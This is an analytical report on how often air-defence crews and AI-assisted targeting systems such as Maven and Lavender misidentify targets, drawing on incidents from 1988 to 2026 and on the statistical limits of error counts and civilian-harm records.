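On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's accounts with tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system. The tapes showed the airliner climbing steadily, but crew members had reported that it was descending. One operator had also reported a military IFF code. The investigators thought he had probably left his equipment set to query the area around the airport and picked up a reply from a military aircraft there.

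All 290 people on board died. Aegis had worked as designed, so a count of machine errors would exclude this case, but it is still a misread signal. The design may have contributed, because the ship's large screens did not show altitude and the crew had to read it as a changing number on a smaller screen.

Flight 752 took off from Tehran on 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at US forces in Iraq. Iran's accident investigators reported in 2021 that the crew of a mobile Tor missile launcher had not realigned its radar after moving it. Its bearings were off by about 107 degrees, so the airliner seemed to be approaching the capital when it was flying away. The crew could not get a message through to their command centre and fired without the permission they needed, killing 176 people.

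Iran controlled the evidence for that explanation. A Canadian forensic team, working without access to the launcher or its crew, found no evidence that the shootdown was premeditated, but the Canadian government called Iran's account misleading and incomplete. The misalignment also can't be the whole explanation, because it would have distorted the aircraft's apparent direction but not its altitude, and a cruise missile near its target would not normally climb steadily.

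The Gettysburg, another US cruiser with Aegis, had been in the Red Sea region for four days when it shot down an F/A-18 on 22 December 2024. The cruiser's IFF system and the data link that shares tracks between ships and aircraft had both been faulty for weeks, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift had just taken over without knowing about the IFF fault. The returning jets appeared on the crew's screens as unknown contacts, although several other pieces of data indicated they were friendly.

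The crew themselves judged an "unknown" contact to be a cruise missile. Task & Purpose reports that they fired on two jets. The two aviators in the first ejected and survived, and the missile fired at the second deactivated before impact. In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy blamed poor joint training, poor cohesion in the carrier's group of ships and a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser", meaning that too few people challenged the decision.

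### The 2026 war with Iran

Two friendly-fire incidents in the current war may resemble these, but neither has an established cause yet. On the morning of 2 March, local time, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggests a ground-based system. But NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that a US official said a Kuwaiti fighter pilot fired on them.

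Official sources have not settled the matter. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, lists the three jets as friendly-fire losses without naming a shooter or a cause. Binnie's *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (2026) reports that Iranian pilots have said on state television that their raid into Kuwait caused the confusion, but the pilots have an obvious interest in taking the credit.

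In the second incident, a US F-16 was lost near Oman on 4 December. CENTCOM's preliminary assessment attributes the loss to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). The full investigation continues. It is not known in either case whether the first error came from a sensor, a computer or a pilot.

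### From a list of cases to a rate

Excluding the 2026 incidents, the cases here total five shootdowns between 1988 and 2024. Five is a minimum, because the list omits some known cases, such as India's shootdown of one of its own helicopters in 2019. Misidentifications that destroy nothing are much harder to find. The public might never have heard of the Gettysburg's second missile, which missed, if the first had missed too.

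The inquiries are most useful for identifying kinds of failure, such as overly broad classification rules, silent transponders, a misaligned radar and a crew's misreading of correct data. They are less useful for judging how dangerous each kind is. Mode 4 often failed in exercises, and IFF trouble affected two ships or batteries in these cases, but most IFF failures evidently did not lead to a shootdown. Estimating the risk from a silent transponder would require counting the times one stayed silent and nobody fired.

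No one has published the denominator needed to calculate a rate for all air-defence systems. Even for the Gettysburg, the available figure is the number of times Houthi forces had tried to attack US Navy ships and aircraft since October 2023 (more than 200), not the number of times the Navy's crews had to identify an approaching object. A worldwide average would also be of little use to a pilot, because most air-defence units spend most of their time at peace, whereas all five shootdowns took place during fighting or within hours of it, when the crews were expecting an attack.

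## What do the records of AI-assisted targeting show?

The public record of AI-assisted targeting contains many figures on speed but very few on error. An attacker whose missile hits the wrong building in enemy territory may never find out, unlike an air-defence crew that shoots down a friendly aircraft. Most of the public evidence on error comes from two cases. The first is the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which is a single known error with no usable denominator for calculating a rate. The second is the 10% error rate that Israeli intelligence officers attributed to Lavender, a system said to mark people as suspected militants. That rate has a denominator, but it depends on a doubtful definition of a correct identification.

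### What Maven does

The data company Palantir builds the Maven Smart System for the Pentagon. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven first combines drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted communications on one map. Analysts used to collect these from separate systems, sometimes as printouts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project, said people had spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

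Computer vision software then searches the images and draws a yellow box around anything it classes as a potential target. A person can confirm or reject the label. Once a user selects a target, another algorithm uses time, distance and fuel to rank the aircraft and weapons that could strike it. The user can order the strike from the same screen.

Language models, which came later, summarise documents, answer questions in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. According to Military Times, Anthropic's Claude also ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. CSIS, which had access to unpublished Palantir documents, does not mention any legal drafting.

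Accounts differ on whether the language models also choose targets. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, says that the models speed up decisions but do not find targets through computer vision. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. If Manson is right, a language model's mistakes would mostly be in summaries and rankings, where they are harder to notice than a computer-vision error such as a yellow box around the wrong truck.

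### A thousand targets a day, then five thousand

GZERO Media (2026), citing Manson, reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. Manson's book also gives the fivefold increase and, as CSIS notes, attributes it to one anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. No public source defines "process", which could mean anything from detecting an object to approving a strike.

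The number of actual strikes was much lower. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, about 6,000 in the first ten days and 7,800 by late March. That averages roughly 300 a day after the first day.

The capacity figure is more useful for estimating how long anyone could look at each target. At 5,000 targets a day, a new one comes up every 17 seconds around the clock. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the performance of a celebrated cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. If 20 people divided 5,000 targets among themselves over a 12-hour shift, with one person on each target, they would have just under three minutes per target. An army targeter told Manson that he was sceptical of the system at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the software had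 flagged each target.

Maven may well reduce missed detections. Manson says it began to spot people in video footage from Afghanistan whom human screeners had missed. But nobody has published how many of its detections there were wrong, or how many of the targets in Iran that people accepted were misidentified.

### How the school stayed on the list

The school building in Minab was once part of a Revolutionary Guard navy base. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), which reproduces a New York Times report, describes satellite images showing that a fence separated the building from the base at some point between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, and a sports field appeared on the asphalt. The walls were now blue and pink, and the school had its own website.

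US records still classified the building as a naval facility. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the changes and entered a remark about them in a digital tool. Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says the remark had no effect because the tool was not connected to MIDB, the official database from which US commands develop targets. MIDB dates from the 1980s, and people often have to enter changes by hand. Analysts reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but none updated the entry.

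The Minab entry was probably one of many out-of-date entries. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that some targeting data for places such as Syria in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20 years old. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, staff set out to update several thousand old target entries there, and the critical ones alone took more than a year. Iran's navy had not been a high priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the database. There is no public estimate of how many Iranian entries were out of date when the war began.

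*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), also by Bloomberg, draws on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. In late February, the administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack, which left little time to finalize the targets. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, and Maven's output included it among the recommended targets for the first day. Staff in earlier wars had needed hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and check it against the operation's aims, but with Maven much of that work took minutes.

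Several checks might still have caught the mistake:

- Some staff at CENTCOM, the command that carried out the strike, expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this.
- CENTCOM's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site. Such a review had become routine but was never mandatory, and it might not have raised any doubts.
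- Commanders can order an optional step called target vetting, in which officials re-examine the intelligence and any new images. CENTCOM did review its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether this step was part of the review.
- People would normally have looked at each target again in the last day or two. According to Albergotti, they would have asked for a software comparison of old and new images only if something seemed odd. The images that targeting officials were using were seven years old, according to The New York Times.

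According to The New Indian Express's summary of Bloomberg's findings, confidence in the military classification stayed high at every stage. This can happen even when a classification is wrong, if every reviewer relies on the same record. Suppose four reviewers each let through one wrong target in ten. All four will pass only one wrong target in 10,000 if their mistakes are independent, but if they consult the same wrong record, they may pass nearly every target that it gets wrong. The Patriot batteries that mistook a Navy jet for a missile in 2003 had a similar problem.

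Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds, according to Bloomberg's sources. Iranian officials at first said at least 175 people had died, a figure members of Congress were still using in October. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168 deaths. The prosecutor in Minab later counted 156, including 120 pupils, according to Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab*. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) lists 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a clinic worker, which also totals 156. Bloomberg reported in September that more than 150 people had died, at least 123 of them children. The itemised count of 156 is probably the best of these figures, though it comes from a party to the war.

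### AI, data or people?

Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed human analysts for failing to notice changes in satellite images and for either missing public information about the school or failing to add it to the database. The sources thought AI would have been unlikely to make this error. Officials who spoke to The New York Times in March also considered new technology an unlikely cause.

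By September, officials were describing to Bloomberg a chain of failures, including that some CENTCOM staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

These accounts conflict less than the headlines about them do. None disputes that the classification was wrong before it reached Maven. The officials Bloomberg cited added that people had trusted the software to check for such errors. As far as anyone has shown, it was not designed to do so, and Palantir built such a check only after the strike. Palantir's denial could be entirely true even if the officials are right about overreliance.

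Bloomberg's sources are a better guide than Albergotti's to what the investigators concluded, because they were involved in the investigation and Albergotti's spoke before the investigators submitted their report in April. But Bloomberg's sources are anonymous, and outsiders cannot check how much weight the investigators gave to AI. In October, senior officials intended to hold the report back until after the elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. ABC Color reported on 27 November that the findings had still not been disclosed by the Pentagon, which has not published the report as of early December 2026.

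Errors of this kind also happen without AI. In 1999 the CIA mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, partly because of outdated maps. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the resulting air strike killed three people.

AI may still have made the error in Minab more likely by increasing the number of targets. CSIS describes 1,000 targets in a day as ten times what was possible before Maven. If a fixed share of old records is wrong, ten times as many targets will include ten times as many wrong ones, even if the software adds no errors. Shorter reviews would then miss more of them. But the Guard's navy was high on CENTCOM's list, so a smaller campaign might have included the same building.

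Anyone who counts errors by cause has to decide how to classify the misidentification at Minab. A count of errors in AI-assisted targeting would include it, but a count of objects that AI misclassified would not.

### Why one in a thousand is not the error rate

Neither the one known error nor the count of more than 1,000 targets on the first day is suitable for calculating an error rate, so dividing them to get 0.1% would not give a reliable estimate.

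The number of errors is uncertain even for that day. A strike on a sports hall in Lamerd killed 21 people, including seven children, according to a letter to the defense secretary published by the Office of Rep. Crow (2026). A UN fact-finding mission put the number of dead at 22 and attributed the strike to the United States, Hindustan Times reports. The Pentagon denies responsibility. If US forces hit the hall because someone mistook it for a military site, the number of known errors doubles. If they were aiming at something else, the weapon missed and nobody misread the target. The letter describes a probable example of such a miss on 1 September, when one of six US weapons aimed at a communications complex reportedly went astray and killed five people at a wedding nearby.

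Other errors may have gone unnoticed. Journalists could establish what had happened in Minab because the building was full of children and had a website. If a missile had hit a warehouse that the Guard had abandoned years earlier, CENTCOM might have recorded a successful strike, and nobody would have had much reason to correct the record. If only one wrong target in 20 became known, one known error would suggest about 20 in total, or 2% of the day's targets.

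The denominator is also uncertain. Amnesty International found that guided weapons struck the school and 12 structures in the neighbouring compound. It is unclear whether CENTCOM counted these as one target or 13. If a typical target included 13 structures, the rate per structure would be below 0.01%.

The 1,000 targets probably also include different kinds. Outdated records are mainly a danger for fixed sites chosen in advance, while a missile launcher that software spots on live video can be misidentified for other reasons. If, say, 400 of the targets came from old records, one error among them would be a rate of 0.25%, but CENTCOM has published no such breakdown. Military Times cites an accuracy of roughly 60% for Maven's object recognition, but that figure can't be used to estimate how often records cause errors, because the school's classification came from a database and not from an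 image.

An error rate for Maven itself would require another denominator, the number of all targets it recommended, including those that people rejected. Wrong recommendations that reviewers caught count as errors of the system but not of the campaign, and nobody has published their number either.

### Lavender and the 10% error

Someone reportedly measured Lavender's accuracy as a percentage. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They described software that had learned the features of known militants and searched for them in other people. It gave almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants. In the first weeks of the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people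 as suspected militants.

The officers said the army had tested the system about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred marked people and found that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved Lavender's lists for general use. From then on, according to the officers, reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. At that pace, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The check would catch women whom the system had wrongly marked, but not a policeman or a man with the same name as a militant.

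The army denied that it used AI to identify militants. It said the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. This dispute resembles the one over Minab. If the army is right, a wrong name that led to a strike was an analyst's error, but if the officers are right, the software made the error and the analyst had almost no chance to find it.

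Taken at face value, a 10% error rate means that 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were wrongly marked. Sampling adds moderate uncertainty. If the sample contained 300 names and 30 were wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be from 7% to 14%, or about 2,600 to 5,200 people.

A bigger problem is that the staff who checked the sample compared the software's judgement with their own reading of the intelligence, which could also be wrong. One officer complained that the data used to train the system had treated civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. If the staff used an equally loose definition, they would have counted those workers as correct identifications, and the true share of people who were not fighters would be higher than 10%.

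The figure also applies only to the alert threshold in use when the sample was drawn in the second week. The officers said that the list grew and shrank as the score required to be on it changed. Lowering that score would add less certain identifications, so the error rate among the added names would probably exceed 10%.

The 10% is the share of marked people who were marked wrongly, so Lavender's precision was 90%. Its false-positive rate would be only 0.16%, because the 3,700 people wrongly marked were among about 2.27 million residents who were not militants by the army's count. A spokesman could therefore say that the same system was right about more than 99.8% of non-militants. Neither figure accounts for militants the system missed, because the staff checked only people it had marked.

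The 10% figure also does not measure the share of deaths that were mistakes. The army did not strike everyone on the list, and it bombed many of its targets at home, among their families and neighbours. The officers said that in the first weeks the army accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. Sometimes the target was not in the house when the bomb fell, so a strike could kill only other people even if Lavender had identified him correctly.

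## How many errors are missing from official records?

The best evidence comes from northern Iraq, where two investigators visited the sites of 103 air strikes and found that about one in five had killed civilians. The US-led coalition's own figures for the whole country implied a rate of one in 157. Some of the deaths resulted from misread signals, but the investigators did not report how many. The number of misread signals missing from official records is therefore unknown, though it is probably large.

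### How an error drops out of the record

An error reaches an official record only if somebody notices and reports it, and officials then accept the report. Many errors go unnoticed because nothing visibly goes wrong. For example, a bomb that destroys the wrong house, if it is empty, looks much like one that hits its intended target. Near misses often go unreported. NORAD kept no log of its computers' false messages before June 1980, and the public knows about the chatbot's error involving the Chinese ship only because four people spoke to CNN anonymously.

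Deaths are harder to overlook, but the people who fired may not see them. According to the New York Times' *The Uncounted* (2017), most of the civilian deaths in Iraq acknowledged by the coalition fighting the Islamic State (ISIS) were reported by its own crews and analysts, who might notice a civilian car entering the video just before impact. This method works well for bystanders in the open but poorly for families asleep indoors, who are the likely victims when someone mistakes a home for a headquarters.

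The coalition rejected the vast majority of reports from outsiders, usually because its logs had no strike nearby or because the report was too vague about time and place. Some rejections are reasonable. US Africa Command confirmed carrying out strikes near Jamaame, Somalia, in November 2025, but found that reports of 10 to 12 civilian deaths did not meet its standard of proof, according to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes*. A UN-led monitoring network had recorded 12 deaths there but could not separate the effects of the air strikes from those of the ground fighting. However, official totals exclude claims that nobody can prove as well as claims that are false.

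Officials may also acknowledge a death without recording an error. In April 2018 a US drone strike in Somalia killed a 22-year-old woman and her four-year-old daughter, whom the task force had mistaken for an adult man. The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) reports that the inquiry acknowledged the deaths but found that the task force had followed standard procedures. A search of the files for rule violations would therefore miss this misidentification.

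Finally, the files may not show whether AI was involved. In February 2024 US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and CENTCOM's chief technology officer said that Maven had helped to identify targets. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian in the strikes. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) identifies him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A spokesperson first told Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm, that there was no indication of AI use in that strike, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of the 85. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the targeting technology.

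### One strike in five

The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal, who is also a sociologist, carried out the investigation for *The Uncounted*. They chose three areas: the centres of two towns, Shura and Qaiyara, and Aden, a crowded neighbourhood of eastern Mosul. They tried to find every air strike in each area while ISIS held it, including those that hit ISIS. Most investigations begin with reported deaths, which gives a count of errors but not the total number of strikes needed to calculate an error rate.

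Airwars' interview *Counting the Uncounted* (2017) describes how two investigators checked 103 strikes for civilian deaths. They went from house to house, then used satellite images to check for any destroyed buildings they had missed. They left out houses that residents had demolished after ISIS fled. They searched the rubble for bomb fragments and signs of fighters, and checked each reported death with health officials, security forces or local administrators. They found that the strikes had killed 75 civilians. The coalition had acknowledged none of these deaths.

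The Iraqi air force had also bombed these areas, so Khan and Gopal asked the coalition to compare the coordinates with its logs. They then calculated the rate for the strikes that the coalition had probably carried out.

| Group of strikes | Number | Strikes that killed civilians | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable coalition strikes | 30 | 6 | 1 in 5 |
| Strikes within 600 metres of a logged coalition strike | 65 | 15 | 1 in 4.3 |
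| All coalition strikes in Iraq, by the coalition's count | about 14,000 | 89 | 1 in 157 |

The investigation's best-known finding, that the true rate was 31 times the official one, comes from dividing 157 by 5. The coalition had acknowledged no deaths from the sample, so Airwars cannot be right to describe the figure as 31 times what the coalition had acknowledged in the survey areas. The figure may exaggerate the undercount because it compares three built-up areas with the whole of Iraq, where many strikes presumably hit fighters in open country. It could also be too low, because the sample left out western Mosul, where the fighting was probably deadliest for civilians, and everything after December 2016, when more commanders gained the authority to call in strikes.

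The sample was also small. With six deadly strikes out of 30, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 39%. But even 8% is about twelve times the official rate, so the undercount was large. Airwars, which relied on news and social media rather than site visits, estimated in 2017 that coalition strikes had killed up to 3,000 civilians in Iraq, six times the coalition's figure. Its director thought this estimate might be much too low.

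The coalition's strike logs had gaps. An Air Force captain told Khan and Gopal that investigators had the coordinates of every coalition strike. But when Khan and Gopal asked about a strike on 20 September 2015, which the coalition had posted a video of on YouTube, a public-affairs officer replied that the log had nothing for that date.

That video showed bombs destroying the Mosul homes of Basim Razzo and his brother. The caption called the homes a car-bomb factory and the coalition internally labeled them an ISIS headquarters, but they were neither. The strike killed four members of the family. The coalition had filmed the houses with drones in advance, so the decision was not rushed. Gopal said the analysts had seen no women or children in the footage. Khan had pointed out to officers that many women living under ISIS did not leave their homes, so not seeing them was weak evidence that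 a house was military.

The Razzo strike was clearly a misidentification, but the one-in-five rate also includes strikes on real ISIS targets that killed people nearby. Khan and Gopal write that such strikes caused some of the deaths and that "many others" appear to have resulted from flawed or outdated intelligence. If half of the deadly strikes hit the wrong target, the rate of deadly misidentification would be one in ten.

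The total rate of misidentification could still be higher than 20%, because a wrong target counts as a misread signal even when nobody dies. Most residents of Shura had left before the bombing, so a bomb on the wrong house there would probably have killed no one. So one in five is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the rate of misread signals. It also doesn't measure errors by AI-assisted systems, because all 103 strikes took place before Maven reached Iraq in December 2017.

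### The van at Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. A van approached along a nearby road, and US aircraft fired on it, killing two men and maiming a third, Barakat Ahmad Barakat. He said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press.

The military reviewed the case and concluded that the men had shown hostile intent by ignoring warning shots. NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) draws on a redacted copy of that review, which NPR obtained by suing the Pentagon. The warning shots landed 15 to 20 metres in front of the van. The driver, travelling at 15 miles per hour on an unlit road, would have had two or three seconds to react. A pilot had reported secondary explosions, a possible sign of weapons on board, but the reviewers could not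 establish what they were. They apparently never contacted Barakat. An analyst recommended a top-secret annex for any intelligence that the men were combatants, but CENTCOM later found no record that anyone had written it.

The reviewers also treated the lack of metadata in photographs of the burnt-out van as evidence against the claim. Metadata are hidden data that can record when and where an image was taken, and social media sites usually remove them. Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm*, written by an Airwars staff member, reports that this objection did not seem to appear in any of 1,300 earlier reviews. The Pentagon opened a second review in 2023 but has never released the result.

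Maven's role became public only in 2026, through Manson's book. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) writes that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in the attack. If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected the vehicle, and people misidentified the men in it as a threat. As with Minab, whether the case counts depends on what the list is meant to cover, but for seven years nobody outside the military could have known that AI was involved.

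### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven also arrived in Somalia in December 2017. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), a joint investigation by Airwars and The Intercept, compares the two years on either side of that date. The first three rows below come from a summary of that article, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026).

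| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier number of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so the larger number of strikes accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from a rise in deaths per strike.

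Those 35 are irrelevant to whether targeting became less accurate, but they may still be relevant to whether Maven contributed to deaths. Its purpose was to find more targets faster, so if it caused some of the additional strikes, it contributed to the deaths that followed, even if accuracy did not fall.

The change from one in seven (about nine harmful strikes out of 64) to one in five (at least 31 out of 153) is weaker evidence than it looks. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, chance would still produce a gap this large roughly one time in four.

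The rules for strikes also changed in spring 2017, when the Trump administration declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Before that, officers needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. According to The Nation's *Death From Above*, a target also had to pose a threat to the United States, but after the change membership of the militant group al-Shabab was enough. Approval also moved down the chain of command. Looser rules could raise both the number of strikes and the harm per strike even without any software. About eight months of the "before" period fell under the new rules, so the comparison does not cleanly separate the effects of the old and new policies, let alone the effects of policy and Maven.

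More scrutiny might also have raised the later count. Amnesty International investigated five strikes in one region and reported in 2019 that it had found credible evidence of 14 civilian deaths. Airwars relies on local and outside reporting, so it tends to document more deaths in years with more investigators.

The biggest obstacle is that the number of strikes that used Maven is secret. If Maven doubled the risk of harm from 14% to 28%, but officers used it in only a quarter of strikes, the overall rate would rise to just 17.5%. With 153 strikes, nobody could distinguish that increase from chance. Shabibi is right that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, but these figures are not evidence that it made targeting less accurate either.

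### Estimating the missing incidents from two lists

When two groups have compiled separate lists of incidents, researchers can use the overlap to estimate how many incidents are on neither list. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many in the next catch are already marked.

Suppose a military log has 40 incidents and a monitoring group's list has 30, and 12 are on both. The group found 12 of the military's 40, or 30%. If it was equally likely to find any other incident, its 30 entries are 30% of the total, which is therefore 100:

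total = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The two lists together contain 58 different incidents, so if the total is about 100, about 42 are on neither list. Because only 12 incidents appear on both lists, chance alone could put the total anywhere from roughly 75 to 145.

The calculation assumes that being on one list does not make an incident more or less likely to be on the other. Suppose there were really 200 incidents, 80 in towns and 120 in remote areas. The military's list has 36 from towns and four from remote areas, and the group's list has 27 from towns and three from remote areas. If the lists are independent within each type of place, they will share about 12 incidents in towns (36 × 27 / 80) and probably none in remote areas. The lists' lengths and overlap are the same as before, so the formula again gives 100, half the true number. The estimate is too low because conspicuous incidents are more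 likely to be on both lists, which increases the overlap and makes coverage look better than it is.

Separating the two groups only partly solves the problem. The estimate for towns is 81, which is close. For remote areas the overlap is zero, so the formula fails because it would require dividing by zero.

Copying incidents from one list into another causes the same bias. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths in 37 incidents, while US forces have confirmed five deaths in five incidents. Airwars includes every death that US forces confirm, so all five incidents should be among its 37. The formula then gives a total of 37 × 5 / 5 = 37 incidents, as if Airwars had missed none.

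Two lists can also overlap less than they would by chance, which makes the estimate too high. If aircrews mostly record vehicles hit on open roads while journalists mostly visit ruined houses, the overlap might be only four incidents, and the estimate would rise to 300. Poor matching also raises the estimate, because a strike with different dates on the two lists looks like two incidents and is left out of the overlap.

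With three or more lists, statisticians can use the pattern of overlaps to estimate some of the dependence between the lists. But adding lists doesn't help count an incident that everyone recorded as a success, because it could never appear on any of them. For AI-assisted strikes, a military list would first need to identify which strikes were AI-assisted.

### Incident databases and reporting proposals

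Public databases of AI incidents mostly depend on the press. The OECD's monitor, for example, publishes AI-generated summaries of news reports. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) attributes the Minab school strike partly to Maven's "algorithmic recommendations". Officials had already called new technology an unlikely cause, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

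Another entry, from eight days earlier, OECD's *AI-Driven Targeting in Iran Leads to Civilian Harm and Raises Global Concerns* (2026), covers the same campaign and attributes strikes on civilian sites to "algorithmic errors". Someone who counted each entry as a separate error could count the same strike twice. The monitor carries a disclaimer that its entries are not the OECD's official views.

Bureau of AI, a smaller register, added the Barisha strike on 26 November 2026, seven years after it happened. The entry, *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, has only one source, an article by Shabibi published eight days earlier. Capture-recapture would be poorly suited to comparing such a register with the OECD monitor, because both find incidents through the news.

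Most proposals for military reporting would be triggered by serious harm. Brian Hudson's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) calls on Congress to make credible evidence of grave harm to civilians the trigger for a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting. In 2023 Representative Sara Jacobs introduced a bill that would have made the Pentagon review cases of civilian harm since 2011. Both proposals would improve the record of deaths, but neither is designed to collect near misses like the boarding of the Chinese ship that officials stopped in time. The EU's AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported, but it exempts systems used only for military purposes.

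Civil aviation has long collected reports of near misses. American pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes their names. Armed forces could collect similar reports in secret and publish only the totals, though they would need staff to do it. In early 2026 the Pentagon cut the workforce of its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90%, according to Air Force Times.

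Recording whether AI was used should be easier. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of Maven, already puts a standard label on AI-generated intelligence products. If that label stayed with a target into the strike record, CENTCOM could have answered the question about al-Rawi.

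## Do tests and red-team trials predict errors in the field?

Tests can help make up for missing incident records because testers, unlike forces in a war, can know what was really in front of the sensor. But a test score predicts errors in the field well only if the test resembled the field. The reported success rate of some targeting software fell by more than half when it moved from one country to another. For the systems that US forces used in Iran in 2026, nobody outside the military can check whether the tests resembled the field.

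### Where Maven's 60% comes from

Three often-repeated figures for Maven come from a Bloomberg report of February 2024. The software correctly identifies about 60% of objects, human analysts correctly identify 84%, and the software's rate falls below 30% in poor conditions. Military Times calls these figures Pentagon data. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of the Bloomberg report, says the 60% came from tests and the analysts were working with the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army formation that used Maven in live-fire exercises.

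Later accounts differ on what "poor conditions" means. Military Times mentions bad weather and poor visibility. Airwars applies the figure to deserts such as western Iraq, where weather can abruptly change the landscape. But according to the summary, Maven was trained largely on data from deserts, and its success rate fell in other environments. Both accounts could be true if a sandstorm makes a familiar desert look unfamiliar, but anyone applying the figures to Iran, much of which is desert, would need to know whether deserts count as poor conditions.

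None of these accounts includes the number of images or a definition of "correctly identify," and it is unclear from them whether the analysts and the software examined the same images. The 60% could be a detection rate, meaning the software missed 40 of every 100 real objects, or precision, meaning 40 of every 100 boxes it drew were wrong. It could also be the share of detected objects that the software labeled correctly, which would exclude both misses and boxes drawn around nothing.

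These measures can differ widely even for a single model. Researchers trained one to find artillery craters in satellite images of fields in eastern Ukraine. The study's abstract, posted by the University of Maryland, gives four figures that a publicist could present as the model's accuracy. The model found 56% of the craters, and 43% of the craters it reported were real. For craters larger than 60 square metres, the figures were 89% and 72%.

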